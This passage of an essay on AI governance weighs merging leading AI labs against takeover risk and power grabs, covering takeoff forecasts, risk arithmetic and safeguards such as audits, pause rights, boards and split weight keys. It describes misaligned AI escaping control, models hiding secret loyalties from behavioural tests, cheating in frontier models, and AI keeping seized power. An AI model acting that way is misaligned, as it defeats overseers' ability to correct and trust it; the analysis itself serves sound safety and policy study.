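If Anthropic's research is going twice as fast as before and Google's has not sped up, the two companies may not stay close. If they started level, then after one year Anthropic would be ahead by what used to be a year's progress. But most of the evidence on Anthropic comes from a single year, and Google could catch up by adopting the same methods.

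### The latest takeoff forecasts

AI Futures forecasts when takeoff will start and how long it will last. In late October, its model's median estimates for the period that Gan studies ranged from 9 to 18 months. The forecasters' 90th percentiles ranged from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so even people known for expecting a fast takeoff thought a slow one was possible.

METR's findings then changed when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected takeoff to start. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate that AI is now making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers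 than all its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened in 2027, they would be less than a year apart.

One of the forecasters' simpler methods extends the recent trend in AI's research judgement and gives a date of July or September 2027. Another extends the speed-up that staff report and gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate. They call their analysis of why the model was wrong highly preliminary, and they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

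These forecasts have shifted a lot within a year and could shift again in either direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their earlier scenario of a very fast takeoff. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

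If the November forecast is right, anyone who wants a merger to reduce takeover risk has little time. Three rival companies could easily spend a year negotiating terms and obtaining approval. In an 18-month takeoff like Gan's, a merger begun at the start would be finished before the most dangerous months if it took a year, but only after the leader had won if it took 18 months. In a nine-month takeoff, both would be too late.

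## Weighing takeover risk against concentrated power

Anyone who wants a merger in time for the most dangerous months has to decide before it is clear which danger is largest. They can still work out what they would have to believe for the merger to be worthwhile. It does more good than harm if:

*tA* > *pB* + *gC*

Here *t* is how much the merger lowers the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, *p* is how much it raises the chance of a power grab, and *g* is how much it raises the chance of gradual disempowerment. *A*, *B* and *C* are how bad the three outcomes would be, in that order. If the merger makes gradual disempowerment less likely, *g* is negative and counts in the merger's favour.

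If the three outcomes are equally bad, only their probabilities matter. If racing labs have a 25% chance of causing a takeover and perfect coordination would cut this to 4%, which is close to Gan's lower-risk case, a merger that achieved this would remove 21 percentage points of takeover risk. It would break even if it raised the other two risks by a combined 21 points. But if the chance of takeover is only 8% and a merger removes a quarter of it, the merger would break even at 2 points.

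The limits change if a dictatorship is better or worse than rule by misaligned AI. The table assumes that all the added risk comes from power grabs.

| Takeover risk | Limit if a dictatorship is as bad as a takeover | Limit if it is half as bad | Limit if it is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 25% to 4% | 21 points | 42 points | 10.5 points |
| Falls from 8% to 6% | 2 points | 4 points | 1 point |

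Davidson's very rough estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%. A merger that doubled this chance would add 10 percentage points. In the first case, the merger would still be worthwhile even if a dictatorship were as bad as an AI takeover. In the second case, it would be worthwhile only if a dictatorship were less than a fifth as bad.

The risk of gradual disempowerment can decide close cases. Suppose a merger removes 2 points of takeover risk and adds 3 points of power-grab risk, and that a dictatorship and gradual disempowerment are each half as bad as a takeover. The merger is then better on balance, by the equivalent of half a point of takeover risk. If it also made gradual disempowerment 2 points more likely, it would be worse by the same amount. Keeping several developers does not rule out gradual disempowerment either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025)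 warns that people would fare badly if several very powerful AI systems competed for a long time without any of them winning.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without a merger. If regulating separate labs would cut the takeover risk from 25% to 12%, the benefit of a merger that cut it to 4% would be 8 percentage points instead of 21.

### How likely a takeover is

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave one of the most alarming recent estimates of AI takeover risk from a prominent researcher. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of takeover within three years was high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In the interview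 *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where he spoke as a private citizen, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's note on a single Western project, put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Their figure dates from 2024 and has no deadline, while Christiano's estimate of about 50% covers three years at full speed, so the two are not directly comparable. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "not unreasonable", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Someone who gives that figure for extinction should usually give a higher one for takeover, because people might survive a takeover.

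If a merger cut the takeover risk by a quarter, the risk would fall by 12.5 percentage points on Christiano's full-speed estimate and by less than 2.5 on Forethought's. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records eight speakers who think AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger comes from the people who use them. On that view, a merger would barely reduce the risk of AI takeover and would give a few people a stronger tool.

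A high estimate of takeover risk justifies a merger only if the merger would remove enough of that risk. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, so a careful merged lab might still fail. Removing a tenth of a 50% risk would lower it by 5 percentage points, less than the 6.25 points gained by removing a quarter of a 25% risk.

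Developers could follow Christiano's proposal without merging. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

### Whether rule by people would be better

Some people who study concentrated power see no meaningful difference between human and AI takeover, according to *New 80k problem profile*. They would presumably consider the two about equally bad. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

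Davidson starts by comparing ordinary people with ordinary AI systems. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI for being kind and honest, and can watch its behaviour much more closely than society can watch a person's. But ordinary people and ordinary AI systems do not seize power. An AI system that did so would have escaped its developers' control, which suggests that its training had failed. Davidson thinks it might have failed only partly, leaving the AI with decent values but unwilling to accept human control. A person who seized the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in AI. He also expects an AI system capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler would.

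Davidson sees a weakness in this argument. Developers increasingly train AI by rewarding it for finishing tasks, and a smaller share of the training teaches it to be kind. Testers found cheating in nearly every frontier model in 2026, which suggests that this shift is already causing problems and makes the argument less convincing than when he wrote it in early 2025.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter objected that AI would be much more likely to cause human extinction, because hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, whereas AI could have goals incompatible with human survival. The commenter added that even a cruel dictator usually wants others to love or fear him. Another commenter replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, but a dictator with an AI workforce would not need people and might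 even come to prefer AI companions.

A third commenter thought Davidson was right if AI is easy to align and wrong if it is hard to align. If alignment is hard, a takeover is both more likely and worse, so someone judging a merger who becomes more pessimistic about alignment should often raise both *t* and *A*, unless they also conclude that a careful project would fail anyway.

### Whether anyone could undo it

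The commenter who worried about extinction also argued that people living under a dictatorship might one day get rid of it. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose extinction counts as 100 and living permanently under rulers whom nobody can remove counts as 50. If an AI takeover had a 40% chance of killing everyone and a dictatorship had a 5% chance, and any survivors lived permanently under such rulers, the takeover would score 70 and the dictatorship 52.5, or three-quarters as bad. If the dictatorship's survivors instead had an even chance of overthrowing it within a generation, and a temporary dictatorship counted as 10, its score would fall to 33.5, slightly less than half the takeover's.

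An AI-backed dictatorship might be much harder to end than earlier ones, some of which collapsed after their leader died. AI soldiers could keep enforcing a dead ruler's orders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes a fear that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how countries or companies could make a temporary lead permanent by being the first to seize unexploited sources of power.

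*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more evidence is needed before calling human disempowerment permanent. Concentrated power does not make disempowerment permanent by itself, so anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why courts, elections and other ways of correcting mistakes would fail. This is fairly easy to explain for a ruler with an obedient robot army but harder for a company that only dominates the market. A merger might produce either.

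Of these outcomes, an AI takeover would probably be the hardest to reverse. Christiano defines it as a situation in which people would have no more chance of stopping the AI than an individual would have of stopping the US military. Gradual disempowerment gives people more time to change course, but Kulveit and colleagues describe losses so incremental that people might not see when they need to act.

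### Forethought's verdict and its critics

Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that the answer is unclear than they are in this guess, and they say readers shouldn't feel very sure that centralising would be good.

They think *p* could be large and *t* is small, because a single project would probably intensify the race with China, and regulation could limit racing at home even without a single project. But they have not modelled the trade-off, and they list seven ways their guess could be wrong.

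| Forethought could be wrong if | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Only a single project can protect its models well enough | Separate labs would face a higher risk of theft |
| Governments cannot control racing between Western labs | A merger would remove more takeover risk |
| China speeds up less than the United States does | The American project would have more time to be careful |
| Someone designs a project that shares its AI widely and can resist a coup | A merger would add less power-grab risk |
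| Takeover, or the spread of world-ending technology, is a bigger danger than the authors think | It could outweigh the danger of concentrated power |
| A very good single project is achievable, or the achievable forms of separate development are bad | The realistic choice would favour a merger more |
| Centralisation is inevitable | Only the design of the project would matter |

Events since 2024 have made some of these more plausible. METR's findings on Anthropic point towards a faster takeoff. Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that several companies would struggle to protect their models. But the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic is a warning about concentrated power, because the same government would probably oversee an American project and might not tolerate limits on how it used the AI.

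Davidson and Hadshar also mention a case in which a merger would spread power more evenly. If separate American labs would have left China so far behind that the United States could dominate the world, a slow, bureaucratic single project might let China keep up. They give this case little weight because it depends on so many things going a particular way.

A critic on LessWrong argued that the verdict depends entirely on takeover being unlikely. In the critic's view, concentrated power is a danger only if people control the AI, and separate labs spread power only if several of them build AGI before any one becomes too strong. The critic would prefer rule by almost any human group to losing control to AI. One author replied that even a much higher chance of takeover would not settle the matter, because a single project might make the race with China worse. The author also thought that some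 dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

The critics and authors also disagreed about whether the worst lab or the best one determines the outcome. One critic worried that more projects mean more chances of a fatal mistake, and argued that a single mistake is enough because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. An author replied that one responsible lab could save everyone, for example by solving alignment and sharing the solution. The critic agreed that this would probably help a lot, but doubted that a company would give its rivals something so valuable.

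Suppose each lab has an independent 40% chance of making its AI safe. A single project would then succeed 40% of the time. With five labs, if one unsafe AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, there is a 1% chance of avoiding it, because all five labs have to succeed. If one safe AI is enough to protect everyone, the chance is 92%. The author expected the best lab to matter more than the worst for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. That would be a reason to keep several labs at first and merge them later, provided someone could recognise when to merge them.

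A merger could also make takeover more likely. One commenter abandoned a similar analysis after concluding that President Trump would put a national project in the hands of someone who did not care about the dangers. In that case *t* would be negative, and even someone who feared only misaligned AI would oppose the merger.

### Why the risks do not simply add up

The formula leaves out how the dangers interact, including how they overlap. If a takeover has a 25% chance and a power grab has an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 40%. Adding the two chances gives 45%, which double-counts the cases where both happen.

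A bigger problem is that an attempted power grab could give misaligned AI a chance to take over. A plotter who lacks public support cannot easily find people to supervise the AI systems that seize power for him, so he has to trust those systems. Suppose a merger lowers takeover risk by 2 percentage points but makes a coup attempt 10 points more likely. If AI systems keep power for themselves in one attempt out of five, the added coup risk raises takeover risk by 2 points, which cancels the merger's reduction. The merger would also make human dictatorship more likely.

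A successful coup could also reduce the remaining risk of an AI takeover, because the new ruler could stop the country's labs from racing. Whether this would make a dictatorship the lesser harm depends partly on how likely a takeover was. Suppose an AI takeover does 100 units of harm and a dictatorship does 10. If the chance of takeover is 25%, the expected harm without a coup is 25, so a dictatorship that removed the danger would be an improvement. But if the AI systems seized a country and handed it over as instructed, they were probably fairly well aligned already, so the chance of takeover may have been lower. If it was 5%, the dictatorship would do 10 units of harm to prevent an expected 5. It might not even prevent that, since other countries could keep racing.

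The safeguards against the two risks also overlap. Better security makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for insiders to tamper with it, and audits can catch both misaligned AI and secret loyalties. Good audits would therefore leave less takeover risk for a merger to remove if done at separate labs, and would reduce the power-grab risk that a merger adds if done at the merged lab.

Some safeguards reduce one danger but increase another. For example, when a lab withholds a dangerous model, its leaders may keep sole access to it. Racing between labs also has mixed effects. Forethought points out that fierce competition gives chief executives an excuse to skip checks that would reveal secret loyalties, so ending the race could close off one route to a power grab.

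### Choosing without knowing which danger is larger

Suppose a government thinks it could be in either of the two cases at the start of this section, and that a merger would raise the chance of a power grab from 5% to 15% in both. The table shows the sum of the two risks, weighted equally, without subtracting the chance that both happen.

| | High takeover risk | Low takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
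| Labs stay separate | 25 + 5 = 30 | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Labs merge | 4 + 15 = 19 | 6 + 15 = 21 |

Merging the labs lowers the overall risk by 11 points if the takeover risk is high and raises it by 8 if the takeover risk is low. To minimize expected risk, a government should merge them if it thinks the high-risk case is more than 42% likely. If it has no idea how likely each case is, it could choose the option that would add less risk if it proved wrong, which is also merging. But if a merger raised the chance of a power grab to 20%, it would lower the overall risk by only 6 points in the high-risk case and raise it by 13 in the low-risk case, so keeping the labs separate would add less risk if it proved wrong.

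The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, looks instead for policies that do reasonably well whatever happens. CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses five scenarios. In Plateau, progress slows. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete. In Diplomacy, governments cooperate after a serious incident or strong evidence of danger. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development.

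CFG began with more than 40 policy options for Europe. Seven of its staff independently scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in every scenario. They also recorded how confident they were in each option and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept 20 and flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious drawbacks in particular scenarios.

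By this method, a merger of the leading labs would probably get a controversy flag, since it could help greatly in Takeoff but leave a harmful monopoly in Plateau. The flag means that a government should look closely at where an option could go wrong, not that it should reject the option.

Other measures do better across the scenarios. The ones CFG rates most urgent include AI safety research and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. A government would need these experts as much to regulate several labs as to run a single project. Forethought recommends developing better security and reliable ways to prevent secret loyalties because these would also be useful under either arrangement. It thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

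CFG acknowledges that its scores are subjective and do not capture how policies affect each other. Its method also tends to leave out measures that matter in only one scenario. A plan for an emergency merger might be useless in four of the five scenarios and vital in Takeoff, when there would be no time to write one. Preparing the plan would keep that option open without merging the labs yet. But it could also give a power-seeking leader a ready-made way to take over the labs, and 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient.

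## Designing one national project against both rogue AI and power grabs

An emergency merger plan would be less dangerous if it also set out how to restrain the merged project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven measures for a project run by the US government, which deal mainly with loss of control and catastrophic misuse. She leaves concentrated power outside her scope, though she says it deserves serious attention. Forethought's report on coups proposes safeguards against power grabs. A project would need both sets of measures, which sometimes conflict.

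### Reporting a danger and stopping a training run

Engineers would probably be the first to see that a model was dangerous, so Hastings-Woodhouse's first measure is to get their warnings to top decision-makers. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. When she wrote, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. For emergencies, she would copy CRITIC, the US government's system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

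An engineer might also disagree with a manager about whether there was a danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, sends such disputes to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the engineer's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a similar procedure, with a stand-in to argue the case for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. She would also strengthen whistleblower law. It now protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about a model that has not yet done anything.

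These channels would help against both dangers, since an engineer could use them to report a director who asked for a secret loyalty to be built into an AI. They stop working if the director replaces the engineers with AI. Forethought therefore wants different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI could do all the work.

The second measure is a right to pause. Any engineer could halt a training run by going to one senior colleague on duty, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer would have about an hour to justify the halt. A longer pause would need approval from higher up, which would limit how long a saboteur could hold up training. Toyota has a similar rule, under which anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

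The project would also make planned stops before pre-training, after it, before staff used the model internally, and before the model got access to more systems or data. At each stop, the technical team would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that it was safe to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that kept to the rule would probably have to pause. The first adviser hopes a merged lab would do the same.

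### A board the president could dismiss

A board of civilian experts would judge the safety cases, and a supermajority would have to agree before work continued. This third measure needs an act of Congress, so the project's director could not abolish the board. One template is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's could forbid a training run. She would limit her board to technical safety as far as possible, so that it could block a model but not decide what to do with one.

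The Supreme Court has since made such a board easier for a president to control. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it ruled 6–3 that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) says the ruling extends to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of Hastings-Woodhouse's models. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes similar protections at dozens of agencies as precarious. The Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors on the same day, but an AI safety board might not get the same exception.

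Careful drafting could limit the damage. Suppose a five-member board splits three to two in favour of a training run, and the president dismisses the two objectors. If the law requires approval by four-fifths of sitting members, the remaining three can approve the run at once. If it requires four votes regardless of vacancies, they have to wait until the Senate confirms a fourth member who agrees with them. Even so, the board would be a weaker check on a reckless president with a friendly Senate than on a reckless director.

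### Auditors and risk monitors

Hastings-Woodhouse's fourth measure is to put two oversight teams inside the project. An audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and that the rules worked. She suggests a special inspector general, like the one that monitored the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe at every planned stop, but would have no say in how to respond. This separation matters because a manager who is allowed to accept a 1% risk and badly wants to continue has a reason to estimate it at 0.9%. There is no established way to make these estimates, so even an honest team could be badly wrong.

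Forethought would have auditors look for secret loyalties too. A disloyal model might have learned to pass every behavioural test, so the auditors would also need access to its internal workings, training data, training code and the record of who changed that code. Several people would review every change to the code. After training, staff would compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters them, and store it in several places. A separate team would then try, under realistic conditions, to plant a secret loyalty or obtain a model without safeguards.

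Dividing the work makes a plot harder because more people have to join it. If secretly building a loyalty into a model required the help of three teams, and each had an independent 20% chance of agreeing, the plot would succeed less than 1% of the time. If copies of one AI system did the work of all three teams, the chance of success could be 20% again.

The director could still withhold information from the auditors. Forethought prefers outside auditors because they have fewer conflicts of interest, but thinks a company might give them less access than its own staff. In that case, internal teams could run the deeper audits. An inspector general has legal authority to demand an agency's records, and the findings would normally reach Congress. These measures would help little if the auditors relied on the project's own AI to interpret what they see.

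### Foreign crises, verification and a speed limit

A project that overestimates its foreign rivals will take unnecessary risks. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that they had rushed because of wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a separate geopolitics division track China, because the people building AI might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. The division would also prepare for five crises: a pause by the American project, a threat of war, China reaching AGI, the theft of model weights, and an attempted coup by people inside the project.

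A plan for responding to a coup might involve shutting the project down or sending in the army. The plan would be of little use if the army's robots ran on the project's models, so enough of the armed forces would have to remain independent of those models.

Verification is a separate measure meant to make an international slowdown possible. Nothing physical in a data centre distinguishes a forbidden computation from a permitted one, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure how enriched uranium is. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants one of the Department of Energy's laboratories to develop chips that can enforce an agreement, for example by running only with a licence. A proposal she cites estimates that a convincing prototype of one design would take about 18 months of concerted work. The laboratory could cooperate with foreign governments, as the United States did in 1988 when it and the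 Soviet Union jointly tested ways to detect nuclear explosions.

Such chips could reduce takeover risk in every country that accepted them. They would also give whoever issued the licences great power, including the power to shut down any other developer, so the project should not issue the licences itself.

The last measure is a limit on how much AI may speed up AI research. If research went 30 times as fast, the overseers would have at least 30 times as much to review in the same period. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speed-up and wants the board to approve how much authority AI systems receive. Slower automation would also guard against a power grab, because it would make it harder for a director to do without human staff.

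The limit would be hard to enforce. METR's estimates of the recent speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Under a limit of two, the director could have cited the low estimate to argue that the project was complying, while the overseers cited the high one to argue that it wasn't. The limit would also reduce the project's lead over China, so a government in a hurry would be tempted to raise it.

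### Rules for the AI itself

Forethought would put rules against coups in government contracts and in the model spec, the document describing how an AI should behave, which developers train it to follow. The AI would obey the law, refuse to help anyone evade the project's security or build secret loyalties into AI systems, and never use government work to benefit a political party. No official would command enough military AI to stage a coup alone. Large forces might need orders from several people, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. A more speculative rule would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens, so only human soldiers could be used against an uprising.

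Someone still has to decide what the rules mean in disputed cases. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote them, it may serve intentions they kept secret. If it predicts and obeys the rulings of an official committee, the committee itself could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, it may act on an unforeseen loophole. Forethought's firmest advice is to test the rules and the models on as many strange cases as possible before anyone depends on them.

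The rules also conflict somewhat with guarding against rogue AI. A robot that disobeys its commander because it thinks an order is illegal is using its own judgement against human control, and to an observer this could look like the start of a takeover. Refusing and reporting is safer than intervening. Forethought suggests that AI systems alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup, which leaves people to decide what to do next.

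A director could order staff to retrain the AI without the rules. Publishing the model spec, or at least a redacted version, would let outsiders test whether the models still followed it. Contracts also give some protection, because a government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service on its own. If the government owned the project, it would be on both sides of the contract and that protection would disappear. Forethought therefore prefers a public-private partnership to nationalisation, although the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how hard a government can press a private partner.

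### A project that only trains models

Rules on conduct leave a powerful organisation in place, so another approach is to narrow its role, for example by giving it a monopoly on training only. In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's note on a single Western project, a commenter proposed restricting such a body to pre-training, tests for catastrophic risks and the further training those tasks required. More than five companies would do the remaining work.

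The project could not sell to the public. Forethought also suggests restricting its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These limits would stop it from using superhuman AI and monopoly profits to shape public opinion. Since no other Western body could increase the compute used in pre-training, the main domestic race would end.

The design would solve part of the problem in the earlier example, where a government replaces its civil service with AI and the only supplier can raise its price steeply once the officials have left. Companies selling versions of the project's model would compete on price, provided the project charged them all little for it. But a minister who suspected the AI's advice was biased could not learn much by consulting a second company's model, because both would come from the same pre-training and a secret loyalty planted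 there might survive in both.

The project would also keep the AI systems that do its research, so its director would still have sole access to the strongest research AI in the country, the tool most useful for planting secret loyalties. The commenter thought more work was needed to see whether anyone could limit such a body's power.

Funding is another difficulty. A project that may not earn much would most likely need government money, and an annual budget would give politicians leverage over it. Congress could fund it for several years at a time, which would make it less dependent on the president but also harder to discipline.

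### Selling access and older weights

A co-author of the note pointed out in the same discussion that a monopolist has a reason to sell mediocre models at a high price and keep the best for itself. A training-only project would therefore need rules on what it had to hand over. Forethought suggests two such rules for a leading lab, which would have to offer cheap access to models close to its best and sell the weights of older ones. The same rules could apply to a single project.

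When outsiders can use the models but the models stay on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse and block it, but it can also block critics.

The rule on weights is meant to keep buyers within a factor of ten of the best model in effective compute, which is a little more than three doublings. If effective compute doubles every year, buyers could be as much as 40 months behind, so the rule would hardly matter. If it doubles every month, they could be at most a little over three months behind. The rule therefore allows a shorter lag as takeoff gets faster, whereas a fixed limit on the leader's head start in months would not.

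A project that jumped straight to a model with a thousand times the compute of its last one would have no intermediate model to sell. The law could close this loophole by requiring the project to also train a model a tenth of the size, which would add roughly 10% to the cost of the training run if both models used the same methods.

Once a company has a copy of the weights, ending a subscription can't take away its knowledge of them. If the project turned hostile, the buyers could keep using their models, including to examine newer ones. But their copies would lose value, since one more tenfold advance would leave them a hundredfold behind.

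More copies also mean more chances of theft. If each of five buyers had an independent 10% chance of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. The stolen model would be weaker than the project's best, but it might still be good enough to help with a biological weapon. Selling only to companies with excellent security would reduce the risk of theft but leave fewer organisations able to check the project.

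### Where the safeguards collide

Forethought tries to settle the conflict over access by treating each kind of ability differently.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Breaking into computers | First the people who secure critical systems, then others once the worst flaws are fixed |
| AI research | Employees in several teams, and auditors |
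| Political and general strategy | The public where possible; otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

The scheme is sensible, but it depends on separating abilities that one model may combine. A model that is excellent at programming will probably be good at both AI research and hacking. The project could train versions of the model to refuse certain requests, but outsiders would then have to trust that the project's leaders were not using a version without those refusals. Forethought wants the project either to avoid making such a version or to have several parties approve and monitor any use of it.

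Secrecy causes a similar conflict. Auditors need the training code to check a model for hidden loyalties, but each auditor with access is another person a foreign spy could bribe for it. Without auditors, the project could hide what it is doing. Forethought would give full information to many employees, officials, expert bodies and legislators from all major parties, and a redacted version to the public. If the project's director controls security clearances, the director could use them to exclude persistent auditors.

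Some ways of stopping rogue AI could also help someone seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt any training run alone. A mistaken halt would delay training, which is tolerable. Forethought also wants hard-wired off-switches for military robots, but a single switch for all of them could be used in a coup. Davidson thinks a plotter who controlled 10% of an army's AI might succeed if the other 90% did nothing, and someone who held the off-switch for that 90% could keep it from acting.

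Requiring several people to agree reduces this risk but makes a real emergency more dangerous. Suppose five officials each hold a switch. Each has an independent 5% chance per year of wanting to misuse it and, in a real emergency, a 70% chance of being reached and convinced in time.

| Who can stop the system | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of stopping it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
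| Any one of the five | 23% | 99.8% |
| Any three of the five together | 0.1% | 84% |

For a training run, the first arrangement is better, because stopping unnecessarily does little harm, while failing to stop when needed could be fatal. For an army, the choice is much harder. The officials would also not be independent in practice if they all relied on the same AI adviser to identify emergencies.

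### Rules can change, but so can rivals

Forethought's main objection to all such designs is that checks inside a single project are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A single project would share its AI only because the law required it to, and somebody would have to enforce that law against the most capable organisation in the country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a very fast takeoff in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next. That project might hand power back to others, but that would be its own choice.

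Each safeguard has a different way of failing.

| Safeguard | How the project or president could escape it | What would stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' right to pause | Replace the engineers with AI | The board's limits on automation |
| Safety board | Dismiss the members who object | The Senate, and a fixed number of votes |
| Audits | Withhold code or clearances | Whistleblowers and reports to Congress |
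| Rules in the model spec | Retrain the AI | Outside testing and review by several teams |
| Cheap access | Cut off the customers | Courts |
| Sale of older weights | Stop selling newer ones | Buyers keep the copies they have |

Forethought argues that safeguards can work even if a determined leader could remove them. Removing them takes effort and alerts other powerful people, who would lose influence and could resist together. Safeguards that barely slow the work are also harder to remove in the name of efficiency. And some leaders would seize power only if it were easy. This argument is persuasive for a project that grows powerful over several years, but if takeoff lasted a few months, the other powerful people might not have time to organise.

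A better reply is to build some of the checks into the hardware. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founding countries, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds to agree. Each founding country would also have a switch to shut down the data centres. A national project could divide the weights among congressional leaders of both parties, a court, the president and the auditors. A director who defied them would then be breaking the law and would also be unable to unlock the weights.

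MacAskill adds that this must be technically feasible. Chips need the decrypted weights to run a model, so whoever controls the data centre might copy the weights unless the hardware prevents it. With enough chips, the director could also train a new model outside the scheme. Physical checks therefore require someone other than the director to control the compute.

Rival labs are also less permanent than the objection suggests. One lab may pull far ahead of the others, and a government can punish or absorb a lab that gets in its way. Keeping several labs roughly equal during a fast takeoff would require policy, such as the rule on selling weights. Still, a president would find it harder to remove a rival lab, which has its own money, staff and AI, than to remove a safety board, which might take only a few letters of dismissal.

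A commenter on Forethought's note argued, and a co-author agreed, that one project may be much easier to stop than several because fewer people have to be convinced. This helps only while outsiders can still make the project stop, so the timing of the safeguards matters. Congress would be bargaining with several companies that each wanted something from it if it created the board, divided the keys and required the sale of weights before the labs merged, whereas after the merger it would need the cooperation of the project it was trying to restrain.

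## Sharing control of one project among several countries

A national project's safeguards all depend on the government that owns it, which is a problem if the president is trying to seize power. If several countries owned the project together, it would still have no domestic rivals to race, but no government could direct it alone. Forethought argues that if one member became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

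The member countries would have to be independent enough to restrain each other and still agree quickly enough to run the project. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, call the existing voting systems "controversial and unsatisfactory" because it is hard to make decisions efficiently while protecting every member.

### Three designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. One sealed facility in a neutral country such as Singapore would do all the world's advanced AI research. Everyone else would have to keep their training runs below 10²⁴ calculations, and cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that limit, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. MAGIC would begin with models no more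 capable than existing ones and move on only if it could prove them safe. Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rule and do not discuss whether governments would accept the plan.

William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, models an international AI project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which also makes chips, to improve the chance that China will join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop the AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that allies would get a say over only a few decisions,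 while the United States would run the project from day to day.

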